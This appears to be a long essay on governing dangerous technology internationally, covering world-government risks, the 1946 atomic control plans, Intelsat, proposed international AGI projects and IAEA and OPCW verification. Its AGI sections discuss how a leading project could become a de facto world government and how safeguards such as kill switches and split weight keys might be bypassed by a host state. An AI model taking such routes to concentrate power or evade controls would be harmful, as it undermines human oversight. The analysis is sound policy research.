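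Defenders of world government reply that it need not be uniform. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could preserve different societies within it, so that people would still have examples to learn from and perhaps places to move to. A federation could do this by leaving most decisions to its member states. Somin accepts that federalism has often kept governments less centralised than they would have been without it. But central power has grown in the United States, Canada and Australia, and crises often break constitutional limits. Diversity offers little protection against a bad central government if that government can end it, so member states would need powers that the centre could not easily remove.

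### Capture by the strongest member

A body can follow its own rules and still serve one member, if that member wrote the rules. Kleingeld points out that if states had a right to force one another into a union, the strongest state or group would set the terms, and there is no reason to expect the strongest to be the most just. She quotes Thomas Carson, who argued that the great powers could agree on a world state among themselves and force all other states to join.

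Strong states can also get their way without force if they control something that others need. *Doctor Frankenstein's International Organizations*, by the legal scholar Andrew Guzman (2012), gives an example from trade. Developing countries had little reason to accept stronger protection for intellectual property, and years of negotiation achieved nothing. Rich countries then made such protection a condition of belonging to the new World Trade Organization (WTO). Linking intellectual property to trade may have allowed a bargain that suited both sides. Guzman also gives a less generous reading, in which poorer countries had to choose between giving in on intellectual property and losing their place in the trading system. A body that controlled access to a vital technology would give its leading members the same kind of leverage.

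Weaker states try to protect themselves in the founding treaty. *Insuring the Weak* observes that materially powerful states tend to dominate both the creation of international organisations and their later policy. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* reports that legal safeguards were more likely where members were more unequal. Exit clauses appeared in 41% of the constitutions that required unanimity, and in 57% of those that allowed majority decisions with one vote per state. Governments apparently see a right to leave as a partial substitute for a veto. However, that right gives much less protection to a state that depends on what the body supplies, and almost none if the body can enforce its rules on non-members.

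### Officials whose powers grow

Guzman is mainly concerned with a different danger, that states create an organisation to serve them and it then acts against their interests. He calls this the "Frankenstein problem". The members can always control the organisation if they act together, but this may require a large majority or even unanimity, which gives officials room to pursue their own goals.

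A unanimity rule restrains officials who need approval for a new step, but it protects them if they take the step without asking. Suppose the officials of a 30-member body have stretched their mandate. If overruling them takes two-thirds of the members, any 11 governments that like the result can protect them. If it takes all 30, a single government can.

Members also have to notice what the officials are doing. Guzman argues that this is easier when a body has a narrow task, because the founders can define it precisely and see when officials stray from it. A narrow body can also do less damage. But some tasks cannot stay narrow. A trade organisation that limits only tariffs will fail, because governments can protect their industries with import quotas or subsidies instead, so it has to regulate those too. Its scope also partly extends to health and environmental rules, because they can keep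 out foreign goods. A body that limited one weapon would face similar pressure to cover the substitutes. Each extension might be reasonable, but the founders might still have refused the final result if it had been proposed at the start.

Somin fears that strong international institutions could grow into a world state in all but name. He thinks this could be more dangerous than creating one openly, because voters would be slower to notice and organise against it.

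So far, most governments have avoided the problem by limiting either what a body may deal with or what it may decide. The UN General Assembly can discuss almost anything but cannot bind its members. The WTO covers a great deal, but in practice its members decide unanimously, except in dispute rulings. The Chemical Weapons Convention created a body that can affect states' legal obligations, but only in a narrow technical field. Guzman treats the European Union and the Security Council as special cases. He thinks governments' caution helps explain why there are so many international organisations (378 by one count in 1985, up from 37 in 1909) instead of a few with broad powers.

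Giving every state a veto is cautious, but it can remove most of the benefit of having an organisation. Guzman mainly explains what states do, but he says at the end that he thinks they have been too cautious. He believes stronger organisations would harm individual states more often, but that better cooperation on the world's largest problems would outweigh the harm. He does not defend this opinion at length, and it concerns organisations that their members could still control by acting together, so it gives little support to a body that could defy all of them.

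### One mistake, applied everywhere

Even well-meaning officials with a fixed mandate can choose the wrong policy. When one state does so, its neighbours' better results help expose the mistake. Somin argues that competition encourages governments to try new policies, and that the example of the West played an important part in the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. If every country had to follow the same policy, nobody could see how a different one would have worked. Caplan warns that the alarm that led to central action may itself be mistaken. In the passage he quoted on Econlib, he argues that few problems proved as intolerable as they seemed at the time, and that some countries that waged "total war" on poverty ended up starving.

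Whether one decision-maker is more dangerous than many depends on how far the effects of a mistake can spread. Suppose the world could be governed either by ten independent blocs, each with a 10% chance of making a disastrous mistake, or by a single authority with the same 10% chance.

| Who suffers from a mistake | Chance of worldwide disaster with ten blocs | Chance with one authority |
|---|---|---|
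| Only the people governed by whoever made it | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |
| Everyone | 65% | 10% |

The top row applies to most economic policies, where a worldwide disaster requires all ten blocs to fail. The bottom row applies to dangers like an engineered plague that spreads across borders, where one failure is enough and the chance that all ten blocs avoid one is only 35%. Real blocs copy one another, so their mistakes would not be fully independent and the two columns would differ less than shown.

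The bottom row shows that a world without a central authority has catastrophic risks of its own, so the dangers of central power are not enough to rule it out. Bostrom notes that trying to prevent a singleton can sometimes have serious drawbacks and risks too. Somin concedes that world government might prove to be the only answer to some grave danger, but he thinks a few major powers can usually deal with global problems together. Each knows that an agreement would collapse without it, which discourages it from leaving the work to others. This approach suits greenhouse gases, because a handful of economies produce most of them, but it works poorly if any small state could cause the disaster.

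Somin adds that caution should apply to political risks as well as physical ones. He accepts that nuclear war is a real danger, but fear of retaliation has helped prevent it since 1945. If a world government held all the nuclear weapons and became a tyranny, nobody could deter it from using one on a rebellious city.

### A world government that nobody planned

Advanced AI might give a body much more power than anyone intended. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress research note, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar worry that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a de facto world government. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

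If developers can make AGI reliably pursue the aims they give it, somebody has to choose those aims, and the obvious arrangement is to give the project's governing board the final say. The board would then control the AGI and any later systems it helped build. If those systems improved fast enough to produce superintelligence, the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, raise an army quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. It would then share its power only if it chose to.

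MacAskill and Hadshar say this outcome depends on how fast progress is, how long rapid progress lasts, and whether the project can manage without outside suppliers. Rivals would have time to catch up if progress soon slowed, and they could put pressure on the project if it depended on chips made by others. MacAskill and Hadshar do not know how these conditions will turn out, but they think nobody can rule out progress that is very fast, sustained and concentrated.

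The outcome also depends on who runs the project. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own state has far more force and could take it over. A state-run project has no higher authority that could do this, but other countries could threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, unless they received a copy of the AI. Those threats would be less likely to work against a coalition of states, which would have more military power and fewer potential enemies and might control the entire chip supply chain.

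An international project is therefore the hardest kind for outsiders to stop. MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a project run by a coalition to one run by a single government if world government is a serious possibility, because the other members could resist one that became authoritarian. They rely on checks inside the project to make up for weaker checks outside it.

The proposal would limit membership to democracies, partly because of a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join such a project, the figure was 31%. But survey answers are weak evidence of how governments would behave, and excluded states might steal the AI, neglect safety to catch up, or attack the project if they expected to live under a government they had no part in. The proposal would therefore offer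 outsiders large benefits and credible assurances that the project would respect their sovereignty.

They also recommend making any such arrangement temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a fixed number of years. But by their own argument, a project with a decisive lead could ignore the deadline. The agreement would bind the project only if members or outsiders kept the ability to stop it until the renegotiation was complete.

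## Should it own the dangerous technology or only police it?

A global body can restrain a dangerous technology either by running the dangerous part itself and forbidding everyone else to do so, or by letting governments and companies run it and checking that they follow the rules. A body that owns the technology has much more power than one that only inspects it, so it would be more dangerous if it went wrong. But American officials concluded in 1946 that inspectors alone could not prevent a nuclear arms race, and several proposals for AI now follow their reasoning.

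### Why inspection seemed too weak

In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official at the US State Department, asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, chaired the group, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They first tried to design a system of inspection. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) explain why they unanimously gave up on inspection as the main safeguard.

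A country that makes fuel for peaceful reactors has done much of the work of making a bomb. If a treaty allowed the fuel but not the bomb, inspectors would have to judge what each plant was really for. The consultants cited an estimate that one national enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people of every rank as well as meters and accounts. Few able scientists would want such a job. Inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind the people they were watching, and would not know how to look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Any government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would also have a reason to start its own secret programme.

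Ownership changes what counts as a violation. If only an international Atomic Development Authority may mine uranium, anyone else who opens a mine has broken the rules. Other governments get a clear warning at the first step towards a bomb, without having to prove what the miners intended.

The consultants wanted the Authority to own only the steps that supplied raw material, bomb-grade material or weapons knowledge. These were uranium mining and refining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives. States and companies could get licences to run small research reactors, or to generate power from fuel that the Authority had "denatured" by mixing in something that made it unsuitable for bombs. A country that diverted the fuel from one such power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. The Authority would still have produced roughly half of all atomic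 power, because the plants that made the fuel would have generated about as much power as the reactors that used it.

The plan therefore mixed ownership with licensing, and the boundary between them would move as science advanced. The consultants thought the Authority had to do leading research itself to know where to set that boundary.

The Authority would have had a legal monopoly but no means of defending it. Barnard and colleagues did not expect guards to hold a plant against the country around it, so they proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among several countries. If one government seized those on its soil, the others could seize those on theirs and not fall behind. Some organ of the UN, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee the Authority much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. The Authority would thus have been easy to stop, but its ability to stop a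 determined violator would have depended on what governments did once it raised the alarm.

The argument also relied on the fact that uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction and seemed to be plentiful in only a few places. Summerscales (2026) notes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that by the 1950s uranium had proved more abundant, so controlling every mine was impractical. The IAEA, founded in 1957, had the more limited task of regulation and oversight.

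### What happened to the 1946 plan

Bernard Baruch, the US delegate, presented a revised plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority and its licences but added penalties, which states would agree in advance, for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or running a dangerous project without a licence. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Baruch argued that there would be no time for long debate, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working.

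Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order five days later. The Australian delegation at the United Nations (1946) cabled home that his draft treaty would ban making, possessing or using atomic weapons and give countries three months to destroy their stocks. A press report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, adds that governments would have six months to pass laws punishing violations. A committee would consider inspection and sanctions separately.

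Each proposal would have made the other side take the first risk. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to let an international agency take over its uranium while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. OSTI's *International control*, a US government history, adds that Washington wanted to keep the bomb as a deterrent to Soviet troops in Europe while American forces there were rapidly demobilising.

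The Soviet government later made some concessions on inspection. In July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko still thought the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated. In November, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. By December, Gromyko accepted that inspectors could take some decisions by majority vote, but he would not give up the veto over punishment.

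The Commission adopted a report based on Baruch's principles on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In the *New York Herald Tribune* article *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, Kihss (1946) called the veto the only major point of disagreement. In a cable sent the same day, the Australian delegation at the United Nations listed two more objections from Gromyko, who wanted the ban to come first and the whole system to belong to the Security Council. The report went to the Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the plan soon failed.

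Historians disagree about whether the United States and the Soviet Union could have reached an agreement. *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020) argues that they might well have done so if Washington had kept to the approach favored by Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, and Acheson. Stimson changed his mind about the bomb after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and he and Acheson sought to place future atomic weapons under international control through cooperation with the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer also thought the Americans should have dealt directly with Soviet leaders at the highest level, and he described Baruch's plan as a negotiating position that could not have been the basis of an agreement.

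*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. The two governments expected different things from control, their interests conflicted around the world, and distrust had been growing since early 1945. The historian David Holloway writes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that Stalin began a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

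The pessimists have the better evidence, since Stalin's programme began so early. But Gromyko also said that Stalin knew President Truman would not give up American weapons, so we can't tell from his recollection how Stalin would have answered an American offer to disarm first. The episode is weak evidence about whether an international owner could have done its job, because the two sides argued mainly about who should disarm first and who could block a punishment, and they would have had to settle both questions for an inspectorate too.

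### Proposals for a shared AI project

The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would take ownership furthest. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed it in 2023 as the only institution permitted to develop advanced AI. Its member states would share the benefits and enforce a moratorium on all other advanced AI development, though companies could still build narrow systems for particular tasks. They deliberately did not address whether governments would accept the moratorium or what laws would enforce it, the issues on which the 1946 plan failed.

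Proposals for a "CERN for AI" usually ask for less. Governments would jointly fund computers and researchers that few could afford alone, often for work on safety. The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues described is one example. A shared laboratory could give every developer better safety methods, but it would not restrain a race unless its members also stopped racing elsewhere. CERN is also a poor model for a monopoly because its founding convention requires it to publish its results. If a project building superintelligence did that, it would hand the technology to anyone with enough compute.

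Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is much more specific. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, then go on to build superintelligence. Members would promise not to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved and could check that the model would not be able to automate much AI research. The project would thus own the most dangerous work and license some of the rest, as the Atomic Development Authority would have done.

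The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries essential to making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other governments could join by buying equity and accepting the rules. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join. Countries that stayed out but stopped training frontier models would count as "in good standing". They would receive some equity, cheap access to AI and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would cut off AI-related trade with all other countries.

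| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10%, half divided equally and half by population |
| Later investors, including companies | 23%, sold in stages |

Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would get none. The United States could therefore settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as what aims to give the AI, when to deploy it and how to enforce the rules, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, six would have to agree, so any four could block a major decision.

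The draft treaty in the same proposal leaves out the founders' condition. Without it, the United States could reach two-thirds with the votes of later investors and ignore every other founder. If companies bought the whole 23%, and neither their shares nor the reserved 10% carried votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 67 points, or 78% of the votes, and would not need anyone else's support. Under either version, it could block any penalty against itself, a protection Baruch wanted to deny to violators.

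### What Intelsat showed

The voting system comes from Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts its early history. The United States had a large lead in the technology and could have acted alone, but it wanted to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Votes depended on expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1% at first, and its share could never fall below 50.5%.

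Important decisions needed another 12.5 percentage points, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. After 60 days of disagreement, some of those decisions, including those on budgets and contracts, needed only 8.5 extra points, which Canada, Japan and Australia could supply together. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously. An American company managed the system and hired other firms to build it, and by 1969 the system covered every inhabited continent.

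The Americans had quickly obtained favourable terms in Intelsat by promising to renegotiate later, and they kept the promise. New agreements took effect in 1973 that capped the American vote at 40% and began to transfer management to Intelsat itself. This is encouraging evidence that a leading state will share control of a valuable technology and later accept a smaller share. The draft treaty for an AGI project copies the arrangement, with a final settlement due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first.

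But Intelsat never had to prevent a catastrophe, and competition with it endangered no one. The Soviet Union launched a small rival system in 1971, and the new agreements gave members a procedure for setting up separate systems. Competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables eventually contributed to Intelsat's privatisation in 2001. An AGI project that relied on its monopoly to slow a race could not accept rivals so easily, and the United States would give up far more at the renegotiation than it did in 1973.

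Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that the model is attractive because other countries would have real influence over a few decisions, while the United States would run the project from day to day. Its author is nonetheless unsure about the proposal, because the arrangement would be very unusual, its bureaucracy might make poor decisions, and it could concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. The author also admits that the choice of founders is unfair to most of the world's people, expects many of the details to be wrong, and has no current plans to develop the work further.

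### Ownership compared with licensing

The main alternative to an owner is a regulator that licenses national and private AI developers, sets safety conditions and withdraws permission from those that break them. (Draft agreements to prohibit superintelligence would put off the choice for as long as the ban lasted.)

Cheating should be easier to recognise if the global body owns the technology. Suppose it instead licenses 100 data centres, and one of them is secretly breaking the rules. If inspectors catch 90% of cheats but wrongly accuse 5% of honest operators, only about 15% of their accusations would be correct, because honest operators far outnumber cheats. Few governments would risk a confrontation with a great power on such evidence. If only the body could lawfully run such a data centre, finding one run by anyone else would be enough to prove a violation.

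This argument fits AI less well than it fit uranium. A data centre running an existing model for customers may look much like one training a dangerous new model, and nobody proposes that an international project own every advanced chip. Forethought's plan forbids only some uses of large computers, so inspectors would still have to find out what the computers were doing. That difficulty led the 1946 consultants to recommend ownership. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that AI is already in commercial use around the world, mostly in private hands, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. An owner of AI would have an advantage in detection only if it could control some scarce input as firmly as the Atomic Development Authority hoped to control uranium.

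Countries and companies that are ahead give up less under licensing, since they keep their laboratories and pay only the cost of complying. Countries that are behind have less reason to like it, because their rivals keep the technology. Ownership gives latecomers a share in something they could not build, but the leader has to give up its lead. The consultants of 1946 told Americans that their monopoly would disappear within five to twenty years anyway. Forethought instead proposes giving the United States a majority of the votes, help with a training run that might cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and a secure supply of chips. These terms make the project more attractive to the country it most needs, but they also make it look to everyone else like an American project with foreign investors.

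A global body that owned the most capable AI would concentrate more power than a regulator, because it would hold both the technology and the right to stop others from building it. Under a regulator, separate licensed developers can check one another, and their governments can check them, but only while the developers remain roughly equal. If one licensed company or country got far ahead, it would have most of an owner's power without foreign governments on its board. A regulator could also abuse its position by refusing licences to rivals of the firms or states that influence it, but it would have no superintelligent system to use against those rivals.

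The earlier comparison of ten blocs with one authority also applies to mistakes. If one accident could harm everyone, each extra developer adds another chance of disaster, so a single owner might be safer even if it were somewhat more accident-prone than any licensed developer. Without competitors, it would also find it easier to slow down. But licensed developers might all rely on the same safety test. If the regulator had approved a bad one, they could all fail together, which would make their combined risk closer to that of a single project.

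A single owner's mistakes would be harder to notice, because no outside laboratory could repeat its work. The owner might also bring the danger closer. A Forethought proposal suggests training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to keep the project well ahead, even though AGI would then arrive sooner. This tradeoff is worthwhile only if the project slows down at the dangerous stage.

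### Safeguards for an owner

The oldest safeguard is to place the facilities in several countries. Forethought's version would put half of the project's computing in the United States and the rest on the territory of other founders, and leaders of every founding country would be able to shut down the data centres with kill switches. In 1946, dividing the facilities this way would have given governments time to respond to a seizure, because a country that seized a plant might still have needed about a year to build a bomb. A government that seized half the world's best AI hardware might gain a decisive lead sooner, and it would have a strong incentive to disable the kill switches first.

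The rules for using the switches would be hard to get right. If one founder could shut down the whole project, it could threaten to do so whenever it wanted a concession. Requiring several founders to agree would remove that threat but would make an emergency shutdown slower.

Forethought would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone would need to run a copy. Each founder would hold part of the key, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock the weights. Cryptographers already know how to split a key like this. In the simplest case, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each country receives a different point on the line. One point reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it could cross the axis at any height, but any two points determine the line. A six-of-nine split uses a curve that takes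 six points to determine.

The mathematics is sound, but it protects a stored model better than one in use. The chips have to decrypt the weights to use them, and a government that controls the building might then be able to copy them. Forethought therefore proposes the split only "if technically feasible".

Other safeguards separate the people who build the AI from those who judge whether it is safe. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out several for a project run by the US government alone, but they would apply equally well to an international one. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to approve or refuse the training of each new model. Internal auditors would examine how managers handled risk, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at every checkpoint. Technical staff and leaders could start an emergency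 pause, and staff could raise safety concerns anonymously through a representative.

This separation partly conflicts with the 1946 view of Barnard and colleagues, who wanted the same people to do research and inspect outsiders, since only active researchers would recognise a new way to cheat. That argument is reasonable for inspecting outsiders, but much less so when the researchers are inspecting themselves. A monopoly also makes independent auditors hard to find, because nearly everyone with the right knowledge works, or hopes to work, for the owner. Licensed competitors would at least employ experts with a reason to find fault.

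Some of these safeguards have been used elsewhere. Intelsat used weighted voting, with extra conditions for important decisions. The United States has had a system for rushing urgent intelligence to its leaders since 1959. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that this system cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year, and recommends a similar system for warnings about dangerous AI.

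The safeguards that would matter most against a powerful member remain untested. No group of countries has split the key to a frontier model among its members, no country has given its partners a switch that could shut down its data centres, and no board has had to halt a project when its own government believed it was about to win the race. Governments could rehearse some of this before signing a treaty, for example by splitting the key to an existing model among several capitals to see whether they could still run it safely and at a useful speed. A rehearsal would expose technical faults, but it could not show whether the host country would obey a shutdown order that meant giving up a decisive lead.

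## How would it know who is breaking the rules?

A global body that owns or licenses a dangerous technology has to find out who is using it in secret. The IAEA has done this kind of work for more than sixty years. Its inspectors are good at checking what a government has declared, but finding what it has hidden is much harder, as Iraq, Syria and Iran have shown in different ways. A limit on AI would run into the same problem.

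### How nuclear safeguards work

Safeguards are the IAEA's checks that civil nuclear material stays out of weapons. They begin when a government declares the design of each plant to the agency, showing what material it will hold and how that material will move. The government later reports every change in the stock. Inspectors use the design to divide the plant into areas and decide where to measure.

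The next step is accounting, which is like stocktaking in a shop. Suppose an area starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships out 50 kg. Its books should show 110 kg, so if the operator measures only 107 kg, the missing 3 kg is "material unaccounted for". This figure should be zero at a plant that handles whole items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, because inspectors can count them. A plant that handles powders or liquids will nearly always have some discrepancy, because no instrument measures them perfectly.

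Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. A broken seal shows that someone has opened a container, and a camera records who moved what, so inspectors don't have to measure everything again. Some power reactors run for 18 months between refuellings, and inspectors can rely on the seal on the core until the operator next opens it.

The agency's inspectors compare the plant's records with the government's reports, count and measure the material, and check the seals. They also look for deception, such as false records, dummy fuel or material borrowed from another plant for the day.

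The timetable depends on how much material a bomb needs and how quickly a state could make one. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a bomb.

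| Starting material | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either | 1–3 weeks |
| Either one inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3–12 months |

These times apply if the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. The shorter the time, the more often inspectors have to check.

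Critics think the quantities are too large. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the agency should cut them by a factor of about eight, which would lower the figure for plutonium to roughly 1 kg.

Accounting alone could not meet such a standard at a large plant. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% in the plutonium accounts of a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel. If the plant handles 800 kg a year, the typical error is 8 kg, enough for a bomb. Suppose inspectors set the threshold for investigating a discrepancy so that an honest plant would exceed it by chance one year in twenty. The theft of 8 kg would then trigger an investigation only about 26% of the time, and the theft of 1 kg about 6%, barely above the 5% false alarm rate. Inspectors therefore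 also need seals, cameras and more frequent checks.

### Iraq and the sites nobody declared

Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq and found its declared nuclear material in place. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War that year, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, the research centre that inspectors had been visiting.

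Iraq's accounts had been broadly correct but badly incomplete. In 1993 the IAEA started a review, Programme 93+2, to get better at checking that states' accounts were complete as well as correct. The proposals that needed new legal authority from governments led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that adopts the protocol tells the agency about much more of its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to research that uses no nuclear material, and lets inspectors visit places where it has declared no nuclear material. The IAEA will conclude that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use only if the country has a protocol in force, but adopting one is voluntary.

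An example shows why Iraq's method worked. Suppose a country has 100 declared sites and inspectors visit 20 of them each year, chosen at random. If the country is cheating at one of those sites, and inspectors always recognise cheating when they see it, they have a 20% chance of finding it in any one year and a 67% chance over five years. If the cheating is at an undeclared site, these visits will never find it, but intelligence or a whistleblower could lead inspectors there. The last row of the table is based on an assumed 40% chance each year that a tip leads them to the right place, declared or not.

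| Yearly effort | Chance of finding a declared cheat | Chance of finding an undeclared cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 20 random visits | 20% | 0% |
| 50 random visits | 50% | 0% |
| 100 visits | 100% | 0% |
| 20 random visits and a 40% chance of a good tip | 52% | 40% |

A body with a limited budget should therefore stop adding routine visits at some point and spend the money on finding sites that are missing from the list. Routine visits still matter because they force a cheat to build a separate secret site, which costs more and gives people more chances to notice.

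### What inspectors can see in Iran

Inspectors lost some access in Iran when it stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. In June 2025, Israel, joined by the United States, bombed Iran's nuclear sites. By that November, the IAEA (2025) had inspected many of the facilities the attacks had not affected. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attacks again hit nuclear facilities. In June 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* quoted the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, as saying that an interim agreement required Iran to admit inspectors. Iran said key sites would stay closed until there was a final deal.

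They were still closed in the autumn. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access. A confidential IAEA report followed on 13 November. According to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*, the Bushehr power station was the only facility inspectors had recently been able to visit. Iran had declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025, but the agency did not know exactly where it was or whether it held any nuclear material.

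The agency's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched stock, based on information from June 2025, was 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. That would contain at most about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors would normally check such material every few weeks, but they have not verified it for well over a year. According to HeadTopics' Persian-language report *تضاد دیدگاههای آژانس و ایران بر سر دسترسی به تأسیسات هستهای*, Grossi concluded at the November board meeting that the agency cannot rule out diversion of the declared material from peaceful use until Iran provides information and access. This does not mean that Iran has diverted it.

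Iranian officials reply that the closed sites are the ones the United States attacked, and that normal inspections cannot resume under the threat of further attacks. Iran is still legally obliged to admit inspectors, but any inspectorate would face a similar problem. A government that expects an attack has a reason to hide the location of even lawful facilities, because an inspector's report could help an enemy choose targets. Members of a new body might need to make a believable promise not to attack declared sites.

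### Inspections on demand

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a procedure for inspecting undeclared sites. Under Article IX, any member may demand a challenge inspection, at short notice, of a site it suspects anywhere in another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, and may get as little as 12 hours' notice before inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) arrive in the country.

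The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, can stop a challenge inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The Council has generally sought consensus, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council*, and it can settle most matters of substance by a two-thirds vote. But blocking an inspection takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if any nine of them don't vote to block it. If 31 votes were needed to approve an inspection instead, those nine could prevent it by not voting in favor.

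The accused state can still delay inspectors and limit what they see. According to Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the state may dispute the boundary of the site for 24 hours after the team arrives, and then for another 72 hours at the boundary it prefers. If the two sides still disagree, the state's boundary becomes final. Inside it, the state may use "managed access", for instance by removing sensitive papers and equipment unrelated to chemical weapons.

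The OPCW carried out about 6,600 routine inspections in its first twenty years, but no government has ever requested a challenge inspection. Greengarden discusses several reasons:

- The accuser has to explain its suspicion, which might expose a spy or a method of surveillance. In 2000 the United States accused Iran of holding thousands of tonnes of chemical agents, but it never asked for an inspection.
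- The accused state might demand an inspection in return.
- If inspectors found nothing, a state that had hidden its weapons well would appear innocent.

Greengarden thinks governments could overcome these difficulties by making requests together, relying on public evidence such as videos, and asking again if the first inspection found nothing. He also expects the Council to block requests made in revenge. That seems too hopeful, because the 31-vote rule protects vengeful requests as well as honest ones. The other problems might be easier to solve if the OPCW's own staff chose a few undeclared places for short-notice visits every year, because a visit would then no longer be an accusation by one government against another.

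Syria shows what can happen without such inspections. It joined the convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, all of which were destroyed. In 2017 the OPCW planned to inspect a research centre at Barzah, near Damascus, under a separate decision of the Council. It gave Syria ten days' notice, but Syria asked for a postponement, and inspectors arrived more than five weeks after the original notice. They found no banned chemicals on that visit or on a second one that November. The following April, the United States, France and Britain bombed Barzah instead of asking for a challenge inspection.

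Syria's declaration was incomplete. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* reports that in May 2026, more than a year after Bashar al-Assad's government fell, OPCW experts found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria had been a member for over twelve years by then, and 19 of the OPCW's 26 questions about its declaration remained open even after the discovery. The new government has given the OPCW access to witnesses and more than 100,000 official documents, according to Syria's foreign minister in Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. A challenge inspection might have found some of these weapons earlier, but only if the country requesting it had known where to send the inspectors.

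### Finding AI chips

An AI agreement would have to cover the countries that existing inspectorates examine least. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes that the IAEA reaches conclusions only about selected facilities in China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States. No international inspectorate has had full access to the American and Chinese computer industries.

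In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) survey ways those two countries could check on each other, starting with chips. Advanced AI chips play roughly the part that plutonium plays in nuclear safeguards, because developers need large numbers of them and few companies can make them. Inspectors could register chips as they leave the factory, count those already in data centres, and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this would work better than searching for secret data centres, which may be small and hard to find.

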